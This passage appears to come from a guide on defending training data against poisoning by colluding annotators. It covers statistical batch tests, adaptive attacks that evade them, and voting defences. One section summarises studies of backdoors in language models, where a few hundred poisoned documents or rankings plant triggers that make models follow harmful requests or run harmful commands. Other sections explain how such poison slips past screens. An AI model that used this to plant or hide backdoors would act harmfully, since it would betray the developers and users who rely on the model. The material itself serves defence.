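On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly labelled 94.16% of natural images, and 67.53% of images altered by attackers who knew the whole defence and could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. On ImageNet, the figures were 78.61% and 53.85%, with changes of up to 4 levels. Both pairs were better than those of the rival defences in the comparison. When the attacker computed changes of up to 8 levels on a different network, which is closer to an annotator's position, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 81%.

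Denoising harms natural images. When Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues skipped the screening step and denoised everything, accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.16% to 85.07%. A wrongly flagged batch would also be denoised. Mixed batches were a problem too, because the system denoises either every image in a batch or none. Accuracy was 91.22% when 10% of each batch was adversarial and 81.77% when 30% was. When the adversarial share was low, the screen often let the whole batch through. When it was higher, the system denoised the natural images along with the adversarial ones.

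The MMD threshold above which the system denoises a batch also needs to be chosen carefully. On ImageNet, raising it from 0.025 to 0.03 reduced accuracy under attack from 53.75% to 0.46%, presumably because the screen then missed adversarial batches.

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues built DDAD to protect a finished classifier. They suggest also using it to clean data before fine-tuning a model, but they don't test this. They measured how well an existing classifier labels denoised images, but a provider needs to know what a new model learns from them. To find out, the provider can train one model on some of its trusted photographs and another on denoised copies of them, then compare the two models on natural test photographs. This requires no poisoned data. Until the provider has made this comparison, collecting the data again is the better choice.

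### The cost of rejecting an honest batch

Suppose a provider pays an honest annotator $3 each for 200 photographs taken in a warehouse that the reference set lacks. The test flags them, and the provider throws them away, losing $600 of work. If 40 of the photographs showed high risk and the project had only 250 such photographs, the provider has also lost 16% of that category. It then pays somebody else $600 to photograph the warehouse again, and the test flags the new batch too because the reference set still lacks that warehouse.

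A staff visit to take 50 matched photographs might cost $400. To compare the two policies, suppose that the site caused two thirds of flags like this one, all on honest batches, and that poison caused the rest. The matched test clears 95% of honest batches and catches 84% of poisoned ones.

- **Visit first.** The batch fails again with probability 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.84 = 0.31, and the provider then pays $600 to replace it. The average cost is $400 + 0.31 × $600, or about $590.
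- **Recollect first.** The provider pays $600 straight away. In two thirds of cases the alarm returns and it has to make the visit anyway, which brings the average to about $870.

Visiting first saves about $280, but about 5% of these investigations (1/3 × 0.16) end with the provider accepting a poisoned batch. Visiting first is therefore cheaper overall only if accepting a poisoned batch would cost less than roughly $5,200, which is probably true for common categories. A poisoned batch that dominates the high-risk category could do far more harm, so in that case the provider should both make the visit and get photographs from other people.

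These prices and probabilities are invented, and a provider should substitute its own. The calculation also leaves out a lasting benefit of the visit. The provider can add the matched photographs to the reference set, which can prevent false alarms for the next annotator who works there.

### Treat flagged annotators fairly

Gao and colleagues present their test as a way to find reliable annotators, but it measures only photographs. Even solid proof that a file contains adversarial changes wouldn't show who made them. The annotator might have bought the pictures from someone else, or an agency might have altered the files after receiving them.

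Some honest annotators are more likely to be flagged than others. If VD flags 9.75% of an annotator's batches because of a mild shift, and the annotator submits one batch a month, the chance of at least one flag in a year is about 71%, compared with 46% for an annotator whose batches match the reference set. People with cheap phones or assignments at unusual sites will get most of the extra flags. The provider should compare flag rates by device and site, and extend the reference set for any group with an unusually high rate.

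A p-value alone can justify quarantine and further checks, but it should never lead to an accusation, a dismissal or a refusal to pay. Before acting against an annotator, the provider should have another kind of evidence, such as unexplained differences between the camera files and the submitted ones, and someone who didn't run the tests should review that evidence. The provider should pay for the batch on time while it investigates, since an honest annotator whose batch is flagged has still done the work.

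It should also keep a record that another person could check:

- the files exactly as they arrived, with their hashes and dates
- the reference photographs, feature extractor and settings for each test
- the threshold, and when the provider chose it
- the results of every test, including those the batch passed

The list of passed tests matters because a provider that runs ten checks and keeps only the worst result can make almost any batch look suspicious.

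The provider should let the annotator explain before it decides what to do. A quick question may reveal a harmless cause, such as a new phone or an editing app. But asking may also warn a colluder, so the provider can ask every annotator about device, app and site with each delivery, and save more pointed questions until it has secured the files. When it raises a concern, it can describe the difference it found without revealing the reference photographs or the exact test.

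If the explanation holds up, the provider should return the batch to the training data and remove the flag from the annotator's record. Otherwise the false alarm could count against the annotator the next time an unusual camera triggers the test.

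## Know what the screen will miss

A batch test compares inputs with a reference set, using one choice of features, and averages over the whole batch. Each of these steps can cause it to miss poison. A better test or more data would prevent some of these misses, but others would remain no matter how many photographs the provider collected.

### Attackers who know the test

Most of the detection rates so far come from attackers who ignored the test. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, showed that small changes to one of two sets can hide a difference the tests would otherwise find. In one illustration, the tests could tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs until the researchers altered one set by amounts people would hardly notice.

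Xu and colleagues attacked six tests at once. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images and changes of up to 8 brightness levels, no test flagged more than 28% of the altered sets. The chance that at least one of the six flagged a set fell from 100% to 43%. They then trained a new kernel on altered data so that it would rely on differences that are harder to hide. The table shows how often the tests found a real difference.

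| Data | Six tests, no attack | Six tests, attacked | Retrained kernel, no attack | Retrained kernel, attacked | All seven, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 43% | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 21% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Simulated clusters | 100% | 85% | 100% | 19% | 89% |
| Simulated data with many features | 100% | 73% | 61% | 0% | 73% |
| Particle physics | 100% | 42% | 53% | 23% | 54% |

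Retraining recovered most of the loss on images but did badly on everything else. On two of the data sets, the new kernel missed many differences even without an attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that they had too little training data and that some of the altered sets were too hard to learn from. The first two rows are somewhat reassuring for a provider that screens photographs, though both collections consist of very small pictures.

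The attacker in these experiments knew everything about the tests, including the kernel settings, and computed the changes using the same samples that the tests compared. A colluding annotator wouldn't normally have the provider's feature extractor or reference photographs. Keeping them secret gives only limited protection, because Xu and colleagues found that their attacks carry over between different kinds of test, and the code for SAMMD and USAD is public.

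SAMMD has some protection of its own because it tunes its kernel on part of the incoming batch, so the final kernel doesn't exist until the annotator has submitted the photographs. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker can therefore prepare only for a version with fixed settings. When they tested such an attack, SAMMD still detected it. A provider that tunes the kernel in advance loses this protection.

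Zhou and colleagues tested USAD in a similar way. Their attacker made changes of up to 4 levels to CIFAR-10 images, aiming to fool the classifier while keeping USAD's test statistic low. The table gives detection rates by batch size.

| Statistic | Ordinary attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 20 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
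| PCD alone | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

VD, which measures how spread out the features are, lost the most. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can suppress the change in spread fairly easily, but has more trouble making an image stable under random noise while still fooling the classifier. VD was the best statistic when only a fifth of a batch was adversarial, but the attacker in that case wasn't trying to evade it. Against an attacker who knows the test, a provider should trust the combination more than VD alone.

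USAD's recovery at 20 images is encouraging, since an annotator's batch is usually much larger. But the batches in this experiment contained only adversarial images, so it doesn't show how well USAD would work against a colluder who both knows the test and leaves most of the photographs unaltered.

### Does poison that passes do less harm?

The usual reply to adaptive attacks is that making an adversarial example look natural also makes it less effective.

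Gao and colleagues found that all of their ordinary adversarial examples fooled a trained ResNet-18, but only 61.34% did when they designed the examples to pass the test as well. When they designed examples only to pass the test, 89.08% still fooled the network. If the two aims simply traded off, these examples should have fooled it least often. The drop from 100% to 61% may partly reflect how hard it is to pursue two aims in one computation, and a more patient attacker might see a smaller drop.

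Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues proved in the DDAD paper that the extra error on adversarial images can't exceed d, the distance between the clean and adversarial distributions.

Both arguments are about fooling a trained classifier, whereas planted poison has to damage a classifier during training. An image can do either without the other. For example, a trained classifier may classify unlearnable examples correctly, even though they ruin a network trained only on them. The share of images that fool a ResNet-18 is therefore a poor measure of how much harm they would do in training.

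The theorem looks more promising at first, because it holds for any classifier, including one trained on poison, and it still holds with the two distributions exchanged:

error on natural images ≤ error on poisoned images + d.

So a network can do well on the poisoned images and badly on natural ones only if d is large. In the experiment by Fowl and colleagues, the network classified 99.99% of the poisoned images correctly but only 6.16% of the originals, so d was at least 0.93. The provider would be safe if passing the screen guaranteed a small d.

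A batch can be close to the reference set by MMD and USAD and still be as far from it as the distance d allows. Two sets with no picture in common are at the maximum d, even if every picture in one set differs from its twin in the other by a single brightness level. MMD and USAD measure much coarser differences in the features' average, spread or reaction to noise.

Poison like that of Fowl and colleagues would probably lose some of its effect if it were hidden from the tests, because the tests respond to the same planted features that do the damage. There is less reason to expect this of unlearnable examples. To find out, researchers would have to train networks on poisoned images that had passed a test and compare the damage with that from ordinary poison.

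### Poison in the reference set or the extractor

The tests define normal data by the reference set. Zhou and colleagues state that USAD relies on a clean reference set that represents the data the model will receive. If poisoned examples get into the reference set, the test compares poisoned data with other poisoned data and can miss it.

The effect is easy to calculate for MMD. Suppose a share ρ of the reference set is adversarial and a share π of the batch is, with the same kind of changes in both. The natural parts cancel out as far as they overlap, which leaves

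MMD(reference, batch) = |π − ρ| · MMD(natural, adversarial).

When the two shares are equal, MMD is zero, and a batch of any size passes as often as a clean one would against a clean reference set. If ρ is 10%, a colluder's batch with 20% of its photographs altered differs from the reference set by only 10% of the full distance, so the provider needs about four times as many photographs to detect it as it would with a clean reference set. Honest annotators are also more likely to be flagged than before. Their batches, with π = 0, differ from the reference set by the same 10%, so the test can't distinguish them from the colluder's, and with enough photographs it will flag both.

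A provider's reference set could become 10% poisoned without the provider noticing. For example, the provider might build the set from the work of its five best-scoring annotators, one of whom is colluding and has altered half of what they submitted. It is also risky to add every passing batch to the reference set, because batches with a little poison often pass, and each one moves the standard slightly towards the colluder's work.

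The feature extractor can fail in a similar way. Adversarial images stand out in SAMMD because a network trained on natural images doesn't place them in its usual clusters. But if the network was trained on poisoned data, such as many hens with ostrich patterns labeled "hen", it may place such pictures among the other hens, so their features look normal.

An extractor trained on a mixture of natural and altered images is more dangerous than one trained only on altered images, because it has learned to handle both. The one trained only on altered images handles natural ones so badly that the two groups would probably still look different. Last year's model could have been trained on such a mixture if it learned from the current annotators' work. This is a prediction from how networks learn, and the size of the effect would depend on how much poison the extractor had seen.

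The provider can check for both problems with data it already has. It can check the reference set by comparing photographs taken by different staff members and looking into any difference that site and camera don't explain. It can check the extractor by altering some of its own trusted photographs and seeing whether the test flags them. If one extractor reacts much less than another with a different training history, the provider should stop using it until it knows why. But the first check fails if the same poison has reached everybody's photographs, and the second covers only the kinds of change the provider thought to make.

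### Wrong labels on natural photographs

If an annotator labels an unaltered photograph of a blocked exit "low risk", a test that compares only photographs can't detect the wrong label, because the two samples it compares come from the same distribution. The true MMD is zero, so a larger batch, a better kernel or a different feature extractor wouldn't help. The theorem in the DDAD paper doesn't cover this case either, since it assumes that the images keep their correct labels.

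A provider could test photographs and labels jointly. It needs a kernel for pairs of a photograph x and a label y, such as

K((x, y), (x′, y′)) = k(x, x′) if y = y′, and 0 otherwise.

Two items now count as similar only if the photographs look alike and have the same label. The permutation test works as before, as long as each photograph keeps its label during the shuffling.

To see how well this could work, suppose that half the photographs show high risk and half low risk, and that an annotator swaps the labels of a fifth of each. The number of photographs with each label stays the same. Of all the photographs in the batch, a share w = 0.1 has moved from "high" to "low", and the same share has moved the other way. The joint MMD is then

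joint MMD² = 2w² · MMD²(high-risk photographs, low-risk photographs).

If MMD² between the two kinds of photograph is 0.598, as in the earlier example, the joint MMD² is 0.012. The true MMD² for a test on the photographs alone would still be zero.

The formula shows two limits of joint testing. As with adversarial photographs, the signal shrinks with the square of the share of wrong labels as that share falls. The signal also depends on how well the extractor separates the categories. Blocked exits and empty corridors are easy to separate, but an annotator who confuses "medium" with "high" leaves a weaker signal because photographs in those categories look much the same.

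Testing each category separately, which a provider might do anyway to catch concentrated poison, achieves nearly the same thing as a joint test. A joint test also responds to the number of photographs in each category. This helps catch an annotator who is relabelling high-risk scenes as safe, but it can also flag one who simply works at a badly run site.

The provider's own staff have to label the reference photographs, because the provider needs to trust those labels. An alarm may mean only that an honest annotator reads the instructions differently. If the guidelines don't say whether a half-open fire door is a medium or a high risk, two careful people can produce very different joint distributions.

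Having a second person label a random sample is usually a better check, because it examines each label directly, but it is worse at catching rare wrong labels. Suppose an annotator deliberately mislabels 6 photographs out of 200, or 3%, the share with which Dey and Islam installed a backdoor. Checking 50 of the 200 has an 83% chance of including at least one of the six. But honest people also disagree. In the Reddit study, agreement was around 0.9 after the researchers had removed the careless workers. At that rate, an honest annotator's 50 photographs would produce about five disagreements, and one or two deliberate errors would not stand out among them. People probably agree more often about fire exits than about political opinions, which would make deliberate errors easier to notice.

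### Poisons that need only a few items

A small share of the training data can be enough to install a backdoor in a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents can do it.

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models got more training text, as is normal. The poisoned documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

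The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. This stage is closer to the annotators' work. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Its success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and the same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally and scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard benchmarks.

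The number isn't fixed, however. In its summary of the study, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. In earlier work, tens of examples were often enough, according to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors in fine-tuned models. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a much higher threshold for a backdoor in an agent, a model that uses software tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting conditions of training and didn't show in the training loss.

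Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted early would survive the rest of a realistic training process. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that it can. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. The backdoor made an agent run a harmful command, and a test prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts ran it. By that measure, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, and 13.1% in the smallest.

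That result took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger that was less effective to begin with, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues confirm that backdoors can outlast clean training, but they don't show that a few hundred documents are enough to create a dangerous one.

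A batch average hides this kind of poison because the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) falls with the square of the contaminated share. If 0.00016% of the data were poisoned, MMD² would be less than three trillionths of its value for pure poison. Testing each contributor's data separately helps, but often not enough.

| Poisoned answers in total | Number of colluders | Share of each colluder's batch | Answers the test would need |
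|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 12.5% | 3,200 |
| 250 | 5 | 2.5% | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10% | 5,000 |

With 2,000 answers per person, the provider could expect to catch only the single colluder who wrote 1,000. The threshold in *SilentCall* therefore helps defenders where it applies, because an attacker who needs 1,000 examples for a backdoor must either fill a large part of one batch or recruit more people.

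Collecting more natural data helps the provider against attacks on overall accuracy, but with these backdoors it mostly helps the attacker hide. If the provider doubles its data by asking every annotator for twice as many answers, the attacker still needs about the same number of poisoned answers, so their share of each batch halves. The batch would have to be four times as large to reveal them, but it is only twice as large.

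Removing poisoned items one by one is also hard. Hu and colleagues note that a filter would need to catch nearly all of them, because so few are enough to poison a model. In their tests, poison written as ordinary prose, which gives a filter less to detect, worked better than poison written as example conversations. Testing the finished model's general ability doesn't help either. After the first stage, their poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean ones 58.3%. The poisoned models also never ran the harmful command in a test with ordinary requests.

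### Written answers and preference rankings

Companies that build language models pay people to write answers and to judge which of a model's answers is better. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them. They add that researchers have studied the practical side of such an attack less than the poisoning of public web pages.

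A contractor who writes answers doesn't need a surrogate model or imperceptible changes to poison the data. Nobody has an original to compare a new answer with, so it only has to be plausible, whereas an altered image has to look untouched. At 30 answers a day, one person would write 250 in less than two weeks.

Annotators who rank answers rather than write them usually control only the choice, because a model wrote the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, annotators choose the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the choices directly.

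| Task | What a colluder can alter | Could a test on the texts respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Write answers to given prompts | Answers | Yes, if enough of them are unusual |
| Write prompts and answers | Both | Yes, if enough of them are unusual |
| Rank a model's answers | The order | No, because the texts stay the same |
| Write prompts, then rank the answers | Prompts and the order | Only to the prompts |

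Dishonest rankings are thus a form of wrong label, and the provider has to test the texts and the order together. One option is to compute features for each answer and subtract those of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one. Let m be the average difference for honest annotators. If an annotator reverses a random share λ of the choices, the average becomes

(1 − 2λ) · m,

because each reversed choice counts against the true direction instead of for it. Reversing 10% of the choices shrinks the average by a fifth. If the annotator reverses choices only when a certain topic comes up, and it comes up in 2% of the comparisons, the average shrinks by about 4%, which could easily disappear among honest differences of taste.

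Poisoned feedback can install backdoors. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned the preferences a reward model learns from to make the language model comply with harmful requests when it meets a trigger. They also cite a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, which covers direct preference optimisation and also found such attacks feasible. But they observe that studies of poisoning at this stage often report only the poisoned share and haven't examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. We therefore can't yet assume that 250 dishonest rankings are as effective as 250 poisoned documents.

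The contractor who sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose was probably right to doubt that this made much difference to the model's general quality. Consistent choices about one rare topic might matter more, because few other ratings would contradict them.

The batch tests have faced little of this. Gao and colleagues tried SAMMD on images, and Zhou and colleagues tried USAD on images and video. Neither group tested written answers or rankings. In principle, MMD and VD would also work on text, with a language model as the feature extractor. PCD would need a new design because its random noise suits pixels but not words.

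The bigger obstacle is that honest writers differ in sentence length, vocabulary, tone and favourite examples, while honest annotators using the same phone at the same site take fairly similar photographs. A sensitive test with a few hundred answers per person might flag nearly everybody. The provider could remove most of the difference in style by comparing each writer with their own earlier work, but this assumes that the earlier work was honest. The comparison would also flag writers who had started using an AI tool, which contractors do far more often than they collude.

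## Limit the damage from batches that pass

Some poisoned batches will pass every test, but the provider can still limit the damage they do to the model. The cheapest way is to control which annotators supply which data.

### Assign work so that nobody dominates a category

A colluder does the most harm by supplying most of one category, so the provider should assign sites at random instead of letting annotators choose. Suppose ten sites each supply 25 high-risk photographs, and 3 of the 50 annotators are colluding. If ten randomly chosen annotators take one site each, there is about a 50% chance that colluders get at least one site and a 10% chance that they get two or more, which is at least a fifth of the category. If five annotators split each site equally instead, all 50 take part and the colluders supply exactly 6% of the high-risk photographs.

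Sites differ in size and people drop out, so the provider should also cap each person's share of every category. With a cap of 12 out of 250 high-risk photographs, three people working together could supply at most 36, or 14%. A cap works because this kind of poison loses most of its effect once a modest share of the images is natural. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* reports the same pattern for networks that first learn from images without labels. Accuracy was 70% to 77% when 5% of the images were natural and 80% to 86% when 20% were.

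The cap should apply to each person rather than each account, because one person can open several. If an agency handles its annotators' files before delivery, the cap should apply to the whole agency.

Splitting up the work costs more money, but it makes batches easier to compare. If a site needs 200 photographs at $3 each and a visit costs $40 in travel, sending five people instead of one raises the bill from $640 to $800. When the provider assigns annotators to sites at random, a lasting difference between one annotator's photographs and everyone else's is more likely to come from the person or the device than from the site.

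None of this stops a backdoor that needs only a few items.

### Overlapping work and hidden control items

A control item is a photograph that the provider has already labelled and mixes into an annotator's work without telling them. If an annotator mislabels a share q of the photographs at random, the chance that c control items reveal at least one wrong label is

1 − (1 − q)ᶜ.

With 20 control items, this is 99% for an annotator who mislabels a fifth of the photographs, and 46% for one who mislabels 3%.

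Control items often miss selective sabotage unless the provider chooses them carefully. Suppose 2.5% of the photographs show blocked exits, and a colluder labels half of those "low risk" and everything else correctly. Twenty randomly chosen control items would reveal this only 22% of the time. If ten of the 20 show blocked exits, the chance rises to 99.9%. Honest annotators also make mistakes, so the provider should compare each annotator's error rate on these items with other annotators' rates.

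Colluders can try to identify the control items by comparing the photographs they received. If every ordinary photograph goes to only one person, any photograph that two colluders both received must be a control item. The provider can prevent this by giving each annotator different control items, or by sending some ordinary photographs to two people. Twenty control items for every 200 ordinary photographs add 10% to the labelling bill.

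Control items can't reveal altered pixels. If the provider sent out the photographs, it can find altered files by comparing hashes, or train on its own copies. If annotators take the photographs themselves, the provider has no file in which to hide a control.

The closest substitute is to send two people to the same scene. Comparing their photographs will show whether one of them invented a scene or labelled it wrongly. It won't show whether someone altered pixels by 8 brightness levels, because moving the camera slightly changes many pixels by more than that. But if one of the two is honest, the training set will also contain unaltered photographs of the scene, which limits the harm.

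### Measure what each batch contributes

The provider can also train the model with and without a batch and compare the results on trusted photographs. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, called this "reject on negative impact" and used it to decide whether a spam filter should learn from a message.

The method suited their problem because a single attack message contained enough words to do visible damage. In one attack, such messages made up 2% of all messages but contained more than six times as many words as the whole original training set. In the group's later experiments, the method rejected every message of this kind and about 3% of ordinary ones. Messages designed to block one particular future email had little effect on the emails used for testing, and the method rejected at most a quarter of them. It also made training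 about a hundred times slower.

One altered photograph among thousands has a much smaller effect. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of ways to measure such effects, warns that measuring a single item's influence may require repeating all of training. Testing whole batches takes less computation, but the effect of a batch can still be smaller than the random variation between training runs.

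Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much test accuracy varies between training runs by training the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Only random choices, such as the network's starting values, differed between runs. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

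By contrast, in the case where 10 of 50 annotators alter all of their CIFAR-10 images, training on the altered images lowered accuracy by 0.25 points, so removing one colluder's batch should raise it by about 0.025 points. The difference between one run with the batch and one without it has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.15 = 0.21 points, more than eight times the effect. The colluder's batch would look harmful in about 55% of such comparisons. An honest batch of the same size, which adds about 0.07 points, would look harmful in about 38%.

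Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise. To detect a loss of d points 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the provider needs about

2 × (2.49 × s / d)²

runs with the batch and the same number without it, where s is the standard deviation between runs.

| What the provider removes | Expected gain | Runs needed each way, 10,000 test images | Runs needed each way, 1,000 test images |
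|---|---|---|---|
| One colluder's batch | 0.025 points | About 450 | About 4,500 |
| All ten colluders' batches | 0.25 points | 5 | 45 |

The smaller test set needs ten times as many runs because most of the variation comes from the limited number of test images. Jordan found that networks that did unusually well on one half of the CIFAR-10 test set did no better than average on the other half. If a provider removes a batch, retrains and gets a higher score, it may therefore just have had a lucky run.

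The figures are more favourable on ImageNet. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a study by Picard that found a standard deviation of 0.1 points between ImageNet runs. Poison also did more harm there, so about 25 runs each way would be enough to detect one colluder in the same situation, though each run takes much longer.

Testing all 50 annotators separately on CIFAR-10 would take about 23,000 runs. The provider can use fewer runs by training each model on batches from a random half of the annotators. For each annotator, the provider then compares the average accuracy of models trained with their batch to that of models trained without it. Every run provides information about all 50 annotators, so roughly 900 runs could be enough, or somewhat more because the changing mix of batches adds noise.

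Contribution testing works much better when one annotator supplies most of a category. Suppose a model classifies 2 of 25 trusted high-risk photographs correctly when trained with such a batch, and 15 when trained without it. One pair of runs is enough to show a difference this large. Removing an honest annotator's batch would normally lower the score. A small provider should therefore save this test for batches that dominate a category, and measure accuracy on that category alone.

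The test is no use against a well-made backdoor.

### Train in a way that resists poison

Fowl and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8 brightness levels, shifting each class towards a specific other class, and then tested several methods of training on the altered images.

| Training method | What it does | Accuracy on natural test images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training on natural images | | 94.56% |
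| Normal training on poisoned images | | 7.25% |
| Adversarial training | Keeps recomputing harmful changes to each image and trains on the results | 83.01% |
| Differentially private training | Limits the effect of each image on a training step and adds noise | 24.61% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the images | 11.94% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another | 10.09% |
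| Cutout | Blanks out parts of images | 8.11% |
| Random noise | Adds noise of up to 8 levels | 6.55% |

Adversarial training helps because the original picture is always close to the altered one. If the attacker changed no pixel by more than 8 levels, a network that learns to answer "hen" for everything within 8 levels of the altered hen will also answer "hen" for the original. This works less well if the training bound is smaller than the attacker's, because the original may then lie outside it.

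Differentially private training limits the influence of each image, which should help most when few images are poisoned. It can't do much when all 50,000 images carry misleading patterns, because many small influences add up.

Adversarial training takes about eleven times as long as normal training if the provider takes ten steps to compute each change. It also lowers accuracy on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training still gave accuracy more than 11 points below that of normal training on natural images. It would therefore probably lower overall accuracy more than the poison that a few annotators could plant. Adversarial training makes sense only if nearly all the data may be poisoned, or if the client also wants a model that resists adversarial examples in use.

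Researchers have since designed poisons to withstand adversarial training. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), two well-known ones work only if the bound used in training is less than half the poison's own. If the poison's bound is 8 levels, training with a bound above 4 levels should defeat them. The paper's own poison reduced accuracy more than earlier ones at training bounds of 2, 6 and 8 levels. With the poison in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*, an adversarially trained network reached 74.5% accuracy, about 21 points below normal training on clean images.

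A less resource-intensive approach is to transform the pictures during training in ways that destroy the planted pattern. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) first trains a network on the poisoned images so that it learns to rely on the pattern. The method then searches up to 18 operations, including shearing, colour changes and blurring, for combinations that make this network fail while keeping the picture recognisable. For the first part of the new model's training, it makes several transformed versions of each picture and uses the one the model performs worst on.

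On CIFAR-10 images with one common poison, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy to 80.0%, compared with 77.3% for randomly chosen transformations. With another poison, the figures were 85.9% and 80.3%. But random transformations did better on two poisons that the search had not covered. A provider that doesn't know what an annotator planted should therefore start with random transformations.

These results come from training sets in which every image was poisoned. Zhe and Sakuma report that their attack, designed for partly poisoned data, still works against adversarial training and several kinds of image mixing. Changing the training method may not make up for letting one annotator supply too much of the data.

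### Let separate models vote

Unlike the measures so far, the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) comes with a guarantee. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each item belongs to only one part, so adding or removing it can change only one vote.

The original method assigns items to parts according to their content. A provider that knows who supplied each photograph can instead put all of an annotator's photographs in the same part, for example by training each of 25 models on photographs from two annotators. A colluder can then affect only one model, no matter how many photographs they alter.

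Suppose the models vote on a photograph of a fire exit, and 17 answer "high risk", 6 answer "medium risk" and 2 answer "low risk". In the worst case, each colluder moves one vote from "high" to "medium", which reduces the lead by two. Five colluders would make it 12 to 11, so the answer would stay the same. A sixth would make it 11 to 12. In general, if the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe against

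⌊(a − b) / 2⌋

colluders, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, subtract 1 from a − b before dividing.)

The provider can calculate this from the votes it sees, even if colluders have influenced some of them. If the vote is 17 to 6 and there are at most five colluders, the winning answer would have been the same without any poison. It could still be wrong, since models trained on honest data also make mistakes.

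The guarantee holds only if colluders cannot influence which model receives their data and each person counts only once, even with several accounts. Training must also be repeatable, so the provider has to fix the random starting values and the order of the photographs. Any feature extractor shared by the models must be trained on trusted data, because a poisoned one could affect every vote.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. In Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, the number of changes tolerated depends heavily on what the attacker can change. This number is the size of the largest attack that leaves at least half of the test images with a correct answer the attacker can't change.

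| Number of models | Accuracy if images and labels are untrusted | Added or removed images tolerated | Accuracy if only labels are untrusted | Changed labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.52% | None | 89.02% | 392 |

A guarantee that covers only nine altered images out of 50,000 is weak, but it becomes much stronger if each of the 50 models learns from one annotator's 1,000 images. Nine colluders could then alter all 9,000 of their images, and the models together would still be guaranteed to classify about half of the test set correctly. This assumes that the annotators' sets of images are as similar to each other as random subsets of CIFAR-10.

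Accuracy is much higher when only the labels are untrusted, because all the models can learn features from the full set of images and need the labels only for the final step. A provider that trains on its own copies of the photographs can use this version. A provider whose annotators take the photographs may get a similar benefit from a published feature extractor, if nobody has poisoned it.

Splitting the training data among models leaves each one with few examples of rare categories. With 250 high-risk photographs and 25 models, each model gets only about ten. If one annotator supplied most of them, nearly every model would have too few to learn from, and those models could outvote the only one that recognises a blocked exit. Giving all the models the same trusted high-risk photographs would help.

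*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the voting method to improve its guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n clean items to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned items in a training set of N. For example, if 400 photographs are enough for a reasonable model, a set of 10,000 could tolerate on the order of 25 poisoned ones. If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence, and large improvements will have to come from models that learn from less data.

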